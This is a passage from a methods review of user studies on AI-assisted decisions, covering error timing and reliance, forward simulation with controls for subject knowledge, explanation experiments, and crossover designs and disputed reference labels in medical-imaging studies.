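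This effect may be larger than it looks on the agreement scale. Half of the misplaced boxes covered a quarter of the face, so a person who corrected every box perfectly would still score 0.125. The rising group scored 0.065 above that level, and the other two groups scored 0.115 above it. This comparison is rough, because someone who moved a box to the wrong place could score below 0.125.

It is also unclear whether early failures caused the difference. The rising group judged three-quarters of the misplaced boxes in the first half of the session, and the falling group judged three-quarters of them in the second half. The difference may have arisen because people checked the boxes more carefully at the start.

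The second experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the same final session. In the first session, 354 people worked with a classifier that was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of 40 images. The researchers then told them that the model was being updated with feedback from all users. After five seconds, everyone began a second session with the same 40 images in the same order, and the classifier was right on 60% of them.

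In the first session, average agreement in the three groups was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70, so people had responded to the difference in accuracy. In the second session, it was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, with no significant difference. Feedback quality averaged 0.78 in all three groups, and the ratings did not differ detectably either (p = .821). The one small difference was on misplaced boxes, where feedback quality was 0.68 among people whose classifier had improved, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 in the other groups. Pesenti and colleagues say this may be noise.

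The results suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But every participant heard about an update, so we can't tell whether the announcement mattered or whether seeing 40 new images would have been enough to change their expectations.

Pesenti and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from earlier ones. Students in the cooking experiment chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the model. Task difficulty may also matter. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) let users correct a face detector over several sessions and found no order effects on trust, but their images were clear. Pesenti and colleagues blurred theirs because obvious errors might leave little room for order effects, and the effect they found was on difficult images.

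Another possible reason is that the manipulations differed in strength. People in the rising group still saw 8 correct boxes among the first 20, whereas the insect experts who started with errors saw 21 wrong answers in a row. A normal shuffle is much closer to the milder version. With 40 items and 16 errors, even 12 errors in the first half would be unusual. The face experiments are therefore a better guide to how much harm ordinary random order does, at least in tasks where people can check the answer themselves.

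### One error at the start or the end

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found a recency effect with only one error. They showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants imagined they were looking for security threats in a military setting or for social media content harmful to children. In most groups, the AI made one false alarm, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point in between; the other groups saw no errors. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

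Average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest after a severe error at the end (2.72), compared with 3.35 after a mild error at the end. The effect of timing was clear when the analysis included people who saw no errors (p < .001). Without them, the effects of timing (p = .047) and severity (p = .043) were only just significant, and the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors was not significant (p = .08).

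Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most damage, particularly in the military setting. But the significant comparisons they list for that setting are between a severe error at the end and either a mild error or no error. They list no significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the start, the comparison that would test timing directly. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect such a difference.

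The result is compatible with the primacy effects because the experiments measured different things. An error on the last image can affect a rating given immediately afterwards, but it can't affect any earlier decision. People who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications, during which they could regain their trust, and some wrote that they did. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced reliance and late errors reduced it only temporarily. Experimenters studying reliance should therefore worry more about errors at the start, and those using a single questionnaire should avoid putting an error immediately before it.

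### A practice exercise that lowered reliance

Some researchers show people an AI's failures on purpose, hoping to teach them when to trust it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested one such exercise on 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone judged two batches of ten reviews with advice from an AI that was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, three groups examined eight more reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. They said whether its advice was correct, adjusted the highlighted words that explained it, and then learned the right answers. A control group judged the same number of extra reviews in the normal way, without feedback.

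The exercise did not make reliance more appropriate. Among people who did it, agreement with the AI fell from 68% to 66%, the switch fraction from 34% to 28%, and accuracy from 67% to 63%. The fall in accuracy was significant, but the changes in reliance mostly were not. Three groups did the exercise in different orders, and none of the tests for an effect of order was significant. The switch fraction fell furthest, from 39% to 29%, among those who started with the AI's worst examples. After the exercise, 14 people who had started with the best examples matched or outperformed the AI without simply copying it, compared with nine in each of the other two exercise groups and 11 in the control group.

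He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses reduced reliance, but they have little evidence that the timing was responsible. Participants had already judged ten reviews before the exercise, so it gave them their first feedback on the AI but not their first impression of it. Half of the advice in the exercise was wrong, so participants who expected the next batch to be similar had good reason to rely on the AI less. Tiredness could also have contributed to the fall in accuracy, because the session took 51 minutes on average.

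### Choosing an order

The simplest option is to give everyone the same fixed order. Everyone then gets the same first impression, which reduces noise when comparing groups. The disadvantage is that the result may depend on that order, for example on whether the first error happens to be absurd. Using several fixed orders, each equally common in every group, reduces this risk.

Constrained randomisation keeps most advantages of shuffling while limiting how uneven the sequence can be. The experimenter divides the session into short blocks, puts the same number of errors in each and randomises the order within each block. Pesenti and colleagues spread the errors evenly within each session of their second experiment to limit order effects. This is probably the best choice for a study that isn't about timing, because it requires nothing extra and works whether early or late errors have more influence.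 Participants might learn to expect a fixed number of errors per block, but that is unlikely if the blocks are unmarked and there is no feedback.

An experimenter studying the timing of errors should randomly assign people to see most errors early or late. This design needs more participants and a final block that is identical for everyone. Without that block, the groups judge the wrong advice at different points in the session, as in the first face experiment. Researchers comparing several explanation types also have to balance the order of those types.

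Practice trials can undo any of these arrangements. If the AI makes no errors in practice, everyone starts with a good impression of it, as the radiologists in the mammography study did after ten correct suggestions. If it makes many more errors in practice than in the main task, people may start too sceptical. Nourani, King and Ragan suggest showing experts both correct and incorrect examples at the start, but did not test this. A reasonable rule is to use the same error rate in practice as in the main task, for example one error in four if the AI is right 75% of the time. Feedback during practice helps novices notice the errors too, but it also gives them a first impression they might not have formed on their own.

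### A schedule for 20 X-rays

Suppose that an experimenter has ten easy and ten difficult X-rays, wants the AI to be wrong on five of the 20, and can write right or wrong advice for any of them. She divides the session into five blocks of four. Each block contains two easy X-rays, two difficult ones and one error. One participant's schedule might be:

| Positions | Difficulty, in order | Wrong advice |
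|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | difficult, easy, easy, difficult | position 3 (easy) |
| 5–8 | easy, difficult, difficult, easy | position 6 (difficult) |
| 9–12 | difficult, easy, difficult, easy | position 12 (easy) |
| 13–16 | easy, easy, difficult, difficult | position 15 (difficult) |
| 17–20 | easy, difficult, difficult, easy | position 17 (easy) |

The computer draws a new order within each block for every participant. The five errors can fall in 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of positions, and there are never more than two in a row. Everyone sees exactly one error in the first four items and two in the first eight. One participant in four still gets an error on the first X-ray. The experimenter can prevent this by restricting the first error to positions 2 to 4.

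The schedule balances difficulty because an error on an easy task may lower people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites this finding from work by Raux and Dreyfuss. In the schedule above, three errors are on easy X-rays and two on difficult ones. The experimenter can make four versions with different sets of wrong answers. Two versions keep this split, and the other two reverse it and start with a difficult error. Together, the four versions contain 20 wrong answers, so each X-ray has wrong advice in exactly one version and right advice in the other three.

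To test the effect of timing instead, she can show the same 20 X-rays to two groups. Both groups judge the same 12 X-rays first, with the same three errors, but one group sees those errors among the first six and the other among the next six. The last eight X-rays contain the other two errors and appear in the same order for everyone. If the group that saw the errors earlier follows the AI less on these eight, that is evidence of primacy; if the other group does, that is evidence of recency. With 100 people in each group, each group makes 200 decisions on wrong advice and 600 on right advice in the last eight, although the 200 all concern the same two X-rays.

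## Separating knowledge of the model from knowledge of the subject

People may follow an AI less after seeing it fail without learning when it will fail again. Forward simulation can test whether they have learned this, because participants predict the AI's answer to each item, whether or not they think that answer is right. For example, a radiologist who knows that a model mistakes old scars for pneumonia should predict "pneumonia" for a patient who has scarred lungs but no pneumonia.

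Scores for predicting a model's output are hard to interpret because good models mostly give the right answer. If a model is 90% accurate, a radiologist who reads every X-ray perfectly and has never used the model can predict its output 90% of the time by giving the right diagnosis. A student who had worked out part of the model's rule and could predict 80% of its answers would appear to understand the model less well than the radiologist.

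### What two controls do to the score

Real radiologists make mistakes, and some are the same mistakes as the model's. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who predicts the model by giving their own answer is correct when both are right and when both are wrong:

prediction accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Here q is the model's accuracy on the items in the study, and r and w are the reader's accuracy on items the model gets right and wrong, respectively. Suppose the model tends to fail on difficult X-rays, so r is 90% and w is 60%. If q is 90%, the reader correctly predicts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85% of the model's answers while knowing nothing about the model.

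Experimenters can disclose the reference answer before they ask for the prediction, so that participants don't need to know the subject. They can also pick the items so that the model is wrong on half of them. The table shows how three people who know nothing about the model would score under each design, assuming that anyone who sees the reference answer predicts that the model will give it:

| Design | Perfect reader | Ordinary reader | Person who can't read X-rays |
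|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 90%, reference answer hidden | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Model right on 90%, reference answer shown | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model right on 50%, reference answer hidden | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Model right on 50%, reference answer shown | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Disclosure alone puts everyone at 90%, which leaves only ten points for knowledge of the model. The half-wrong sample alone works for the perfect reader, but the ordinary reader still scores 65% because they tend to misread the same X-rays as the model. Matching the right and wrong items for difficulty would fix this, since the formula gives 50% whenever r and w are equal. If the experimenter uses both disclosure and the half-wrong sample, they don't need to match the items.

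Knowing the diagnosis can't raise a participant's score above 50% in the last design, but a general hunch they might have about any model could, such as that computers do badly on blurry images. Testing a group on the same items without explanations shows how much such hunches raise scores.

When participants predict the model's answers, making the model wrong on half of the items removes the advantage of knowing the subject only if each item has two options. With four equally likely options, guessing scores 25%, so the model would have to be wrong on three-quarters of the items for always giving the right answer to score no better.

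Researchers can also keep the model's natural error rate and correct for it in the analysis by averaging participants' prediction accuracy on items the model gets right with their accuracy on items it gets wrong. Someone who always predicts that the model will answer correctly scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages 50%. But with a 10% error rate, 40 X-rays would contain only four errors, so the estimate of accuracy on those items would be very imprecise. A sample in which the model gets half the items wrong allows a more precise estimate, but it gives participants a false idea of the model's accuracy and may lower their trust in it.

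### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran three forward-simulation experiments. In two of them, the model was wrong on half the samples. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 per experiment after screening.

In the first experiment, an image classifier labelled animals as huskies or wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. In a simplified version of this task, the classifier would label every animal on snow a wolf and every animal on grass a husky. If each animal appeared equally often on each background, the classifier would be wrong half the time. Recognising the animal would then not help people predict the classifier's output, but knowing how it used the background would let them predict it every time.

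In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group saw only the images and the answers. Six groups also saw heatmaps of the regions that mattered to the classifier, produced with a different method for each group. The last group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. Heatmaps appeared only during training, because a heatmap in the test might reveal the classifier's answer.

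Average prediction accuracy over the three tests was:

| Task | Half of the answers wrong? | No heatmap | Best heatmap method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Yes | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | No | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | Yes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

People who could tell a husky from a wolf but knew nothing about the classifier should have scored about 50% on the first task. Participants without heatmaps did better than that, presumably because they learned something from the answers they saw in training. Those with the best heatmaps scored another 20 points higher (p < .001), which is good evidence that they learned about the classifier from the heatmaps.

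The leaf experiment is harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge because they expected lay people to know no botany. Using unfamiliar material rules out prior knowledge, but people can still learn about the subject during the session. If the classifier's answers were mostly right, anyone who learned to recognise the two plant families from the training images would also predict the classifier well. People clearly learned something from the heatmaps, but it may have been about leaves rather than the classifier. The difference may not matter to a botanist who hopes to learn from the model.

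None of the heatmaps helped people with the two fox species. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not what about it mattered, which is little help when the species have similar ears and snouts. There may also have been no simple rule to learn, because the researchers chose species that the classifier often confused, and its mistakes might not follow a pattern that people can learn from 15 images.

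Colin and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by the ratio in the last column, which is hard to compare across tasks because its maximum depends on the score without heatmaps. A participant who predicted every answer correctly would get 1.62 on the husky task but only 1.33 on the leaf task. The best heatmaps achieved 54% of the possible improvement with the huskies and 40% with the leaves, so the two results are closer than the ratios make them look.

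### Showing the reference answer before or after the prediction

Colin and colleagues did not show participants the reference answers. They argue that the answers serve no purpose in forward simulation and can bias people, and they criticise an earlier study for showing them during training. Their argument is reasonable for huskies, since most participants can recognise the animal, but less convincing for leaves or X-rays, because people who don't know the right answer can't tell when the model is wrong.

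Experiments that disclose the reference answer before the prediction seem to be rare. The closest example comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of 19 studies with 50 people each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four possible classes, each represented only by an explanation such as a heatmap, and picked the class they thought was right. In the heatmap studies, they also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. Kim and colleagues hid the class names because participants could otherwise have recognised the object and ignored the explanations. Some studies used bird species, which non-experts find hard to identify, and others used everyday objects.

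The researchers then repeated the heatmap studies of everyday objects, this time telling participants what each photograph showed, and accuracy fell slightly. The four options must still have been unlabeled, or participants would have scored close to 100%. This disclosure is weaker than the one in the table of designs, because participants knew, for example, that a photograph showed a teapot but not which of the four heatmaps belonged to "teapot".

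Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led people to prefer heatmaps that neatly covered the object, even when those were not the right ones. They did not test this, but it is a plausible drawback of disclosure, since people who know the right answer may think about which parts of the image the model should have used instead of which parts it did use. Disclosure also requires a reference answer that participants can accept, which is not always available in medicine.

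Other experimenters give the reference answer afterwards, as feedback. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, asked 131 people to predict whether a classifier would label a shoe as an ankle boot or a sneaker. The classifier was 96.7% accurate, but the researchers used four images that it got right and four that it got wrong. After each prediction, participants learned the correct label and the classifier's answer. As an explanation, some also saw a second version of each image that differed as much as possible in features that did not affect the classifier, such as the shoe's colour. This group predicted the classifier's answers better than people who saw no explanations (d = 0.79, a medium to large effect).

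Feedback arrives after participants have answered, so they still need subject knowledge for the current item, and it teaches them more about the subject for the next one. This hardly matters with shoes, but with X-rays, feedback would gradually teach participants to diagnose pneumonia. They would then get better at predicting an accurate model's answers, even if they learned nothing about the model except that it is accurate.

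Mertes and colleagues also asked participants what kind of shoe they themselves thought each image showed. They did this only to help people keep their own opinion apart from the classifier's, and did not analyse the answers. But such answers could serve as another control. The invented X-ray reader's own answers matched the AI's on 65 of 100 X-rays. Suppose that this reader correctly predicts the AI's answer on 60 of those 65 and on 14 of the other 35. The overall score is 74%, but the reader would have scored 65% by always predicting that the AI would agree with them. It is fairer to average the two rates:

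(60/65 + 14/35) / 2 = (92% + 40%) / 2 = 66%

Participants who always predict that the AI will agree with them would be right 100% of the time when it agrees and 0% of the time when it disagrees. Guessing would give 50% in both cases, so both strategies average 50%. The disadvantage of having people answer first is that they may then be more inclined to predict that the AI will agree, just as answering first can change how people use advice.

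### Unfamiliar and invented material

Hiding what the labels mean is an easy way to make subject knowledge less useful. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, did this in a preliminary study with 24 students. Some of the students predicted how a model would classify mushrooms, with the answers labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of "edible" and "poisonous". But they still saw each mushroom's attributes and learned the model's answer after each prediction, so someone who knew mushrooms could probably have worked out which type was poisonous.

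Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, measured how much familiarity with the material matters. Ninety-six English speakers judged whether a neural network had read handwritten numerals correctly. One block contained ordinary digits and the other numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the blocks, and order did not affect the results. The network had misread nine of the 21 numerals in each block (43%). As in the earlier digit experiments, every numeral came with three similar training images as an explanation.

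Participants identified 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% of those on Kannada numerals. They recognised almost all of the correct readings of ordinary digits and 90% of those of Kannada numerals, though these two figures seem to leave out neutral ratings. The explanations were of the same kind in both blocks, so a large part of people's success with ordinary digits came from knowing the digits. A researcher who had tested only ordinary digits might have attributed that success to the explanations.

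Participants judged whether the network was right instead of predicting its answer, so this was not forward simulation. Ford and Keane also conclude that explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar numerals. But everyone saw explanations, so we can't tell how people would have done without them.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented both the subject and the AI. Their 200 participants saw curves that rose and fell at random. The researchers had added a peak to one short stretch of each Class A curve and a valley to one short stretch of each Class B curve. Other peaks and valleys looked similar, so participants needed a heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it.

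The AI always gave the true class, so predicting its answer was the same as knowing the right one. With X-rays, the experiment could not have separated knowledge of the model from knowledge of the subject, because some participants might already have known the right answers. Nobody starts an invented task with that knowledge. The heatmap was visible during the test, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed where the added feature was, not whether it was a peak or a valley.

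Four groups of about 50 people saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered. They correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's answers, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% and 55% heatmaps were clearly worse than the fully correct one, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Because the heatmaps differed only in their position, this is better evidence about the effect of correctness than a comparison of different heatmap methods. Colin and colleagues found that methods that scored better on an automated test of correctness were no more useful to people, but those methods also differed in appearance and complexity.

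Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, a score that fewer than one in 100 people would reach by guessing. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, only 12 named the peaks and valleys, while nine named something else and two named no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, so an experiment that only asks people to state the rule could underestimate what they know.

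Asking people whether they understood the AI would have been even less informative. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

An invented task shows whether people can use a type of explanation when they have no other knowledge to rely on, but not how they would use it in a subject they know. A doctor who sees a heatmap over a lung will interpret it using what she knows about lungs, which may help or mislead her.

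### Changing the model's output instead of predicting it

Researchers can also use a task that people find difficult, but this only reduces the influence of subject knowledge. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked 173 people to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time when they judge such reviews themselves. Some participants worked with a model based on the neural network BERT, which was 90% accurate, and others with a simpler one that added up a weight for each word and was 88% accurate. If people and models make their mistakes independently, someone who just judges the reviews will predict the BERT model's answers this often:

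0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

The figure for the simpler model is almost the same. Participants in the study's seven groups predicted with 53% to 61% accuracy, so they may have known nothing about the models and judged only the reviews. None of the explanations detectably improved their predictions.

Arora and colleagues added a second task, in which participants had three minutes after each prediction to reword the review so that the model became less confident in its classification. They could watch the model's confidence change as they edited. They could not change the experience the review described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not make up an encounter with rude staff. Rewording a fake review does not make it genuine, so the right answer stayed the same while the model's answer could change. Participants therefore needed more than the ability to spot fakes,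 although knowing how fakes are usually written might still have helped.

This task did reveal differences between the explanations. Participants saw explanations only during training, not in the test. People who had trained on the BERT model without explanations reversed its classification of 12% of reviews in the test. Another group reversed 32% after training with highlighted words and a list of 40 words that pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", both taken from a simpler model trained to imitate the BERT model. Two popular methods of highlighting words, LIME and integrated gradients, had no detectable benefit (8% and 14%).

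The result for the simpler model is weaker. People who had seen its word weights reduced its confidence by about 3 percentage points more than people who had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but their 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

People who edit well have learned something true about the model, but it may be only a list of words that affect its answer. They can know that "family" makes the model more likely to label a review fake without knowing how it weighs that word against the rest of the review, which they would need to know to predict its answer. But in a larger experiment with 340 people, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that participants were less accurate at altering an attribute to change a model's answer than at predicting it. Researchers who want a full picture of someone's mental model should therefore use both tasks.

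### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

The main objection to forward simulation is that users need to know whether to follow an AI's answer, and rarely need to predict it because it is already on the screen. Someone who knows that a classifier labels every animal on snow a wolf can predict its answer for any such photograph, but she can correct its mistakes only if she can tell a husky from a wolf herself.

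Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence that the two skills differ, since their participants picked both the right class and the class they thought the model had chosen. With one type of heatmap, Grad-CAM, the results for birds were:

| | Picked the right species | Picked the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 71% | 69% |
| Model wrong | 26% | 54% |

When the model was right, the two questions had the same answer and participants did about equally well on both. When it was wrong, they could often tell which species it had chosen, but they did no better than guessing (25%) at identifying the right one. A study that used only right answers would have missed this difference. With the other type of heatmap, BagNet, participants did about equally well on both questions when the model was wrong (32% and 30%), so the result depends on the type of explanation. Participants could see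 the heatmaps while they answered, so they may have read the model's choice from the display without knowing how the model worked.

Explanations in these studies were not very useful for judging whether the model was right. Accuracy in the main task, which had four options, was only about 40%. In another task, participants saw one answer at a time with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, they found 60% of the wrong answers convincing, compared with 71% of the right ones.

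Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see new information as support for what one already believes. That may be a little harsh, since participants did not know the names of the classes and had little information besides the explanation. People who expect a classifier to be right most of the time also have good reason to accept an answer they can't check. Still, an 11-point difference between right and wrong answers does little to help someone making a decision.

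The cooking-video experiment also separated the two skills, since the students who made fewer mistakes had the less accurate mental model of the tool.

Few researchers have measured both outcomes in the same study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) classifies 97 papers with user studies of explanations by what they measured. It lists 25 papers with an objective measure of understanding, such as forward simulation, and 20 that measured how well people performed with the AI's help. Only five papers are on both lists.

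Baer and colleagues accept that success in forward simulation does not necessarily lead to better decisions, but they call it a minimal requirement. They argue that explanations that don't help people predict an AI in a controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This seems too strong. A label that marks each answer as confident or unsure doesn't help people predict what the AI will answer, yet the invented X-ray reader could have used such labels to outperform the AI.

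The two tasks seem suited to different questions. A hospital that wants better diagnoses should measure the diagnoses people make with the AI's answer on display, and count over-reliance and under-reliance. Forward simulation is more useful for people who need to know how a model will behave before they use it, such as an auditor looking for a shortcut such as reliance on snow, or a manager deciding which cases to send to the model. For them, predicting a wrong answer is valuable in itself.

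To test both how well people predict an AI's answers and how well they use its advice, a researcher can give everyone the same training and then assign them to separate groups. One group sees the correct diagnosis for each new X-ray and predicts the AI's answer, which is wrong for half of the X-rays. The other group sees the AI's answer and makes the diagnosis. If an explanation improves the predictions but not the diagnoses, people have learned when the AI fails but can't use that knowledge, perhaps because they can't recognise those cases without being told the diagnosis. If it improves only the diagnoses, it may be teaching people to read X-rays, or helping them judge when to follow the AI without showing them how it works.

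## Crossover studies in medicine and disputed reference answers

Researchers who test medical AI can rarely recruit hundreds of specialists, so they usually ask a few clinicians to read the same cases with and without AI. This design is called a multi-reader, multi-case study. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends it for programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images. In the fully crossed version, every reader judges every case in both conditions. For example, in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read 360 three-dimensional breast X-ray examinations once with AI and once without.

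Dividing the cases among the readers greatly reduces the amount of reading, but the fully crossed version gives more statistical power for the same number of cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers shared 480 prostate scans, so each read 30. They used AI for half of their scans in the first session and for the other half four weeks later.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

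A hospital wants to know how an AI will affect its own radiologists and its future patients, and hardly any of them will have been in the study. Researchers therefore treat the readers as a sample of possible readers and the cases as a sample of possible cases. The AI may help some readers more than others, and it may help on some cases and do harm on others. In a fully crossed study with R readers and C cases, the variance of the estimated average benefit is roughly:

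variance = V(reader) / R + V(case) / C + V(rest) / (R × C)

V(reader) is how much the benefit varies between readers, V(case) is how much it varies between cases, and V(rest) is the remaining variation, including chance. Suppose that the three standard deviations are 6, 30 and 50 percentage points, and that 9 readers judge 100 cases:

36/9 + 900/100 + 2,500/900 = 4 + 9 + 2.8 = 15.8

The standard error is the square root of this, or 4.0 points. A measured benefit of 6 points is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Leaving out the case term gives a standard error of 2.6 points and makes the same benefit look significant, but that result applies only to these 100 cases. Recruiting more readers would not help much, because the case term alone keeps the standard error at 3 points or more.

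*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* lists several methods of analysis that account for both kinds of variation, some of them with free software. These methods can't make up for an unrepresentative sample, such as nine radiologists who all trained at the same clinic. The FDA allows researchers to include extra diseased or difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. An experimenter who picks cases because the model got them wrong is choosing them by the software's performance, so her study doesn't test the product's benefit.

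### What a washout period can and cannot remove

A reader who remembers an X-ray from the first session may repeat the earlier answer or recall what the AI said about it. A washout period gives the reader time to forget. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case.

Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found that memory could have affected the results of 68 of the 110 radiology experiments they examined. The median gap between readings was 14 days, and the most common was a week. In studies they cite, people who had seen 20 to 40 images recognised them slightly more often than chance after a few minutes to a few days, and one study found no conscious memory after 50 days. With non-medical pictures, people forgot most in the first month but might still remember the rest after a year. Four weeks therefore seems a reasonable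 minimum gap, although the evidence for that exact figure is thin.

A study with a washout period still needs counterbalancing. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, six radiologists made diagnoses from 500 written brain-scan reports without AI, then from the same reports with AI six weeks later. Even if they had forgotten every report by then, they had already practised on 500. Since nobody worked in the opposite order, any benefit of that practice would look like a benefit of the AI.

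Even a counterbalanced study with a long washout can't remove learning, such as the skill the medical trainees gained by practising on lung nodules with an AI. The AI can also change a reader's strategy. Someone who has seen it highlight bone spurs may keep looking for them in the unaided session, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it is. Counterbalancing doesn't cancel this effect, because readers who start unaided don't pick up such a habit from that session.

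There is little direct evidence on how readers' strategies change over a study. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists rating the quality of abdominal scans increasingly disliked the images from one processing setting as the reviews went on, but the researchers found no learning effect over weeks or months. The study is weak evidence about diagnosis because the radiologists were judging image quality.

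### Rereading the same cases on one day

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic physicians in China short written descriptions of 40 patients, each with a different rare disease. The physicians diagnosed all 40 alone, then diagnosed them again later the same day after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model. The study used neither a washout nor a crossover. The model gave a main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale, and its main diagnosis was right for 36 of the 40 patients. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the 27 intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among the 15 senior ones.

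All the physicians worked in the same order, so the improvement of about 26 points includes whatever they gained from a second look at the cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that memory of the first round may have inflated it. The second look probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the physicians could not consult any references between the rounds, and rereading a description does not supply the name of an unfamiliar disease. But no group reread the cases without AI, so the study can't show how small that part was. The ban on references also means that the study compared the AI with memory alone, whereas doctors would normally look up a puzzling case.

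The physicians changed 435 wrong diagnoses to right ones and no right diagnoses to wrong ones. This is weak evidence that they resist bad advice, because they had few chances to be misled. The model got four diseases wrong, and at least half of each group had missed each of these on their own. At most 13 intermediate and 7 senior physicians can therefore have got each one right, so at most 80 of the 808 right first diagnoses were followed by a wrong suggestion. The physicians may also have remembered their first answers and kept them.

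Reversing the order for half the physicians would not have been enough, because those who saw the model's suggestions in the morning could have repeated them in the afternoon. A same-day study can instead rotate the cases, so that each physician gets AI advice on 20 of them and none on the other 20. No physician sees a case twice, so no washout period is necessary.

Experimenters can also show the advice for each case immediately after the physician's first answer, as in the two-step workflow. Haygood and colleagues do not count memory as a source of bias here, because the physician is meant to have the first impression in mind. The FDA gives this sequential design as an example for software meant to provide a second reading, but notes two drawbacks. Physicians get extra time for the second answer, and they may put less effort into the first because they know that help is coming. To discourage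 this drop in effort, experimenters can withhold the advice on a random share of cases and reveal which ones only after the first answer.

### A knee X-ray experiment with two sets of reference answers

The order of the sessions does not affect whether the reference answers are right. In the breast study, the researchers had biopsies for every cancer and biopsies or follow-up examinations for the other cases. In many studies, the only reference is a label from other doctors who looked at the same image. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much an experiment's results can depend on such labels in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*.

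Sixty-eight Hungarian high-school students with no medical training enrolled, and 51 completed two sessions 28 days apart. The students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a classifier, in counterbalanced order. In the AI session, they gave a first answer before seeing the classifier's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap.

The X-rays came from a public repository, where each had a grade from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means no arthritis, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 mean arthritis. Baltay and colleagues used 25 knees with grade 0, 25 with grade 2 or higher and none with grade 1. They had trained the classifier on other X-rays from the repository. They chose these 50 so that, by the repository's grades, the classifier missed arthritis in eight knees, gave false alarms on seven and was right on the other 70%.

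The students got 60.4% right alone and 65.3% with AI when scored against those labels (p = .002). One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels, the students' answers or the AI's predictions, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. They rated 23 of the 50 X-rays as grade 1. On the remaining 27, the students got 78.4% right alone and 80.8% with AI when scored against the panel's grades, not a significant gain (p = .178). These higher scores don't show that the students read the X-rays well, because the panel found arthritis in 21 of the 27, and a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

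The original benefit came mostly from the 23 doubtful X-rays, which the panel could not classify. On these, the advice moved students towards the repository's labels: judged by those labels, it led them to change 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. On the other 27 X-rays, the corresponding figures were 68 and 33 by the repository's labels, and 61 and 40 by the panel's grades.

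The result on the 27 X-rays is not good evidence that the AI was useless. Two secondary tests gave p = .037 and p = .046. In the main estimate, the odds of a right answer were 16% higher with AI (odds ratio 1.16, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.45). The interval includes the odds ratio of 1.23 found with the repository labels. When arthritic and healthy knees are weighted equally, the students' accuracy gain is 4.6 points by the panel's grades and 4.9 by the repository's. This average depends heavily on only six healthy knees, but it suggests that the benefit became less certain rather than disappeared.

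### When the model repeats a mistake in the labels

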